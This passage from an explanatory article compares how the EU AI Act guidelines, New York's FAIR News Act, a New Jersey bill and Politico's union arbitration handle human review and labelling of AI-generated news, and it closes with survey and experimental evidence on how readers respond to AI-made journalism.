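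These interpretations are not yet final. The European Commission approved the draft guidelines on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally once they were available in every EU language. The guidelines will apply only then, although the law itself already applies. Publishers can also follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

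Article 50(4) should improve accuracy at publishers that want to avoid labels, because they have to check the facts to be exempt. But a publisher that doesn't mind labels, such as a website with no editors, could label every page and leave every error in place.

Enforcement will be difficult because a careful review and a careless one can result in the same text. Working time may be the best evidence of how careful a review was. If one person publishes 50 AI-assisted stories in an eight-hour day, a regulator could reasonably ask how they checked the facts in all of them.

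The guidelines also require publishers to make it easy to find the name or function of whoever holds editorial responsibility, along with their contact details, so that a wronged reader has somebody to write to. The publishing company can hold this responsibility itself, which means the blame needn't shift to an overworked editor.

### How New York's bill lost its human review

No American state has a law that requires people to review AI-made news. An earlier version of a New York bill, the FAIR News Act, required human review and approval of AI-generated content, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), which reproduces the opening of each version, lists a section on the oversight of AI systems in the first two but not in the last. Lawmakers also dropped the sections on workplace protections and on telling staff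 which AI tools the newsroom uses.

The remaining bill would require news organisations to label anything that generative AI had "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". It passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025) lists penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

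Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). It was still awaiting her decision on 1 October. In November she vetoed a different bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she considered that bill too broad and a possible violation of free speech. The news bill is narrower but faces a similar objection. However, she had recently approved labels for AI-generated performers in advertisements.

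Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that advertising is a poor comparison, because American law protects it less than journalism. He objects that mandatory labels would force news organisations to publish the state's preferred message. He also worries that courts could order a newsroom to stop publishing unlabelled material, a power that a hostile government might abuse. The concern is serious because an official who wanted to suppress a story could start by asking how much of it AI had written.

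Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, supports the bill, arguing that newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI guidelines whenever they like. He is right about the guidelines, but the final bill would only make newsrooms disclose their use of AI, not keep any promise to check AI-written stories.

The bill is also unclear about what needs a label. Hilke Schellmann, who led CJR's test of meeting summaries, asked whether correcting grammar with AI would be acceptable but using it for research would not. The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, explains that work containing AI-generated material can qualify if people contributed enough of the authorship. The government decides this case by case, so an editor would have to guess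 whether each article is exempt.

New York's exemption depends on whether a person helped to create the text, while the European one depends on whether a person checked it. The table shows how the two would probably apply to news on a matter of public interest, assuming the publisher accepts editorial responsibility.

| What happened | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks every fact in an AI draft and changes nothing | No label | Label |
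| A reporter rewrites much of an AI draft but checks no facts | Label | No label |
| An AI rewrites an article after an editor has approved it | Label | Unclear |
| A template program publishes a story that nobody has read | No label | No label |

New York's bill therefore gives publishers no reward for checking facts. It could still improve accuracy indirectly if editors who dislike labels let AI write less. But the R Street Institute expects some newsrooms to label everything as a precaution, and readers would then learn little from the labels. Small newsrooms might give up AI and cover fewer council meetings.

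A New Jersey bill, A5164, would have gone further by banning news organisations from using AI "in lieu of professionals and staff", while letting journalists use it to help with research and reporting. *New Jersey bill seeking to restrict media use of AI* (Janoski and Knapp, 2025) reports that fines would have started at $10,000 and that the bill was still in committee in August 2025. The bill had not become law by October 2026, when the R Street Institute wrote that no state had a statute on how newsrooms may use AI.

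A ban on replacing staff protects jobs more directly than accuracy. Taken literally, it could stop a publisher from automating reports that staff used to write, even if the program made fewer mistakes.

### The Politico arbitration

American journalists have had more success securing human oversight through union contracts. In 2024, journalists at the political news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified a contract that required managers to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would substantially affect people's work or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to follow Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

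That year, Politico introduced two AI products. "Live Summaries" covered the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate as they happened. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers and cited articles by Politico's journalists. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and later took the case to arbitration, where an independent person decides whether an employer has broken the contract.

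The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to negotiate. The summaries had appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing. They contained factual errors and lacked context, and Politico hadn't corrected them. They had also bypassed the normal publishing system, which probably made them harder for editors to correct. The reports also had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors".

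The NewsGuild represents the winning side, so its account leaves out most of Politico's case. But Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to Press Gazette. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that the company later agreed to close the report builder and not to bring back the live summaries.

The arbitrator accepted that AI was faster. But if the standard was accuracy and accountability, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Better programs could change that comparison, as his "yet" implies, but Politico's contract requires notice and human oversight even if a tool never makes a mistake.

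The ruling also treated the products as journalism. The oversight clause covers AI used in newsgathering, and the arbitrator evidently read it broadly enough to include tools that only summarise a broadcast or existing articles, though a publisher could argue that such tools gather nothing. This matters to journalists whose work a tool cites, because readers may blame them for errors the tool added.

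In this case, the contract kept more false statements from reaching readers, but only because Politico withdrew the products. The dispute didn't test whether a human editor would have made them accurate. An editor would have had little time to check each sentence of a live summary against a recording. The ruling came about 15 months after the first grievances, far too late to correct errors in coverage of a single debate.

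The ruling doesn't bind other publishers. Its influence will come mainly from unions that negotiate similar clauses and cite the case when they enforce them. Many journalists have no union to do this. Only about one in six at American news outlets belonged to one in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. Rottman still thinks union contracts have produced the strongest protections so far. These contracts also avoid his main objection to the New York bill, because the publisher agrees to them.

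### What people say they want and what they like

In surveys, most people prefer news made by humans. The Reuters Institute's 2024 Digital News Report found that 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, according to the broadcasting trade organisation IBC. People were more suspicious of AI in stories about politics or war, and more comfortable with its use for transcription and translation. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, and 62% with news made entirely by humans.

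In the Reuters Institute's (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the share who used chatbots for news each week nevertheless rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, and 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news. General trust in news fell to its lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015, but many things affect trust, so the fall can't simply be attributed to AI.

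People react differently when they compare two finished articles than when they answer a survey and have to imagine what AI-made news would be like. Most readers in the blind test of Data2Story preferred the AI articles to the human ones. However, those were illustrated data stories, which may matter less to people than news about a war.

A larger experiment tested how much difference human editing makes to short news videos. Neil Thurman, Sally Stares and Michael Koliska chose 14 stories and used three versions of each. The human-made videos came from the British news agency PA. For the highly automated ones, a program called Wibbitz took PA's captions and searched media databases for matching clips and pictures. The researchers made a third, partly automated version by replacing images that didn't fit the captions. They showed each of the 42 videos to 100 people, 4,200 in all.

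On average, viewers liked the partly automated videos about as much as the human-made ones, but liked the highly automated ones significantly less. In *Why video journalism is not ready to ditch its editors*, Hook adds that the results varied by story. Human-made and automated videos about Donald Trump received very different ratings, but those about Elon Musk didn't, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Hook runs a news automation consultancy and used to manage RADAR, so he has a stake in the combination of people and programs that did well.

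The experiment supports human editing, but it doesn't show that editing made the news more accurate. All three versions started from captions that PA had already published, and the researchers corrected the pictures, not the facts. They left the music and pace alone, and the automated videos still did noticeably worse than PA's on both. Viewers could see when a picture didn't match its caption, but they would have had much more trouble spotting a wrong number in the caption.

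Readers' preferences therefore encourage publishers to fix the faults that readers can see. Few people look for less obvious ones. According to The Decoder, only 4% of active chatbot users regularly clicked through to the original sources. Readers also rarely know who wrote or checked an article, so a site can easily exploit their preference for human journalists by putting invented reporters' names on AI-written stories, as the Argonaut seems to have done.
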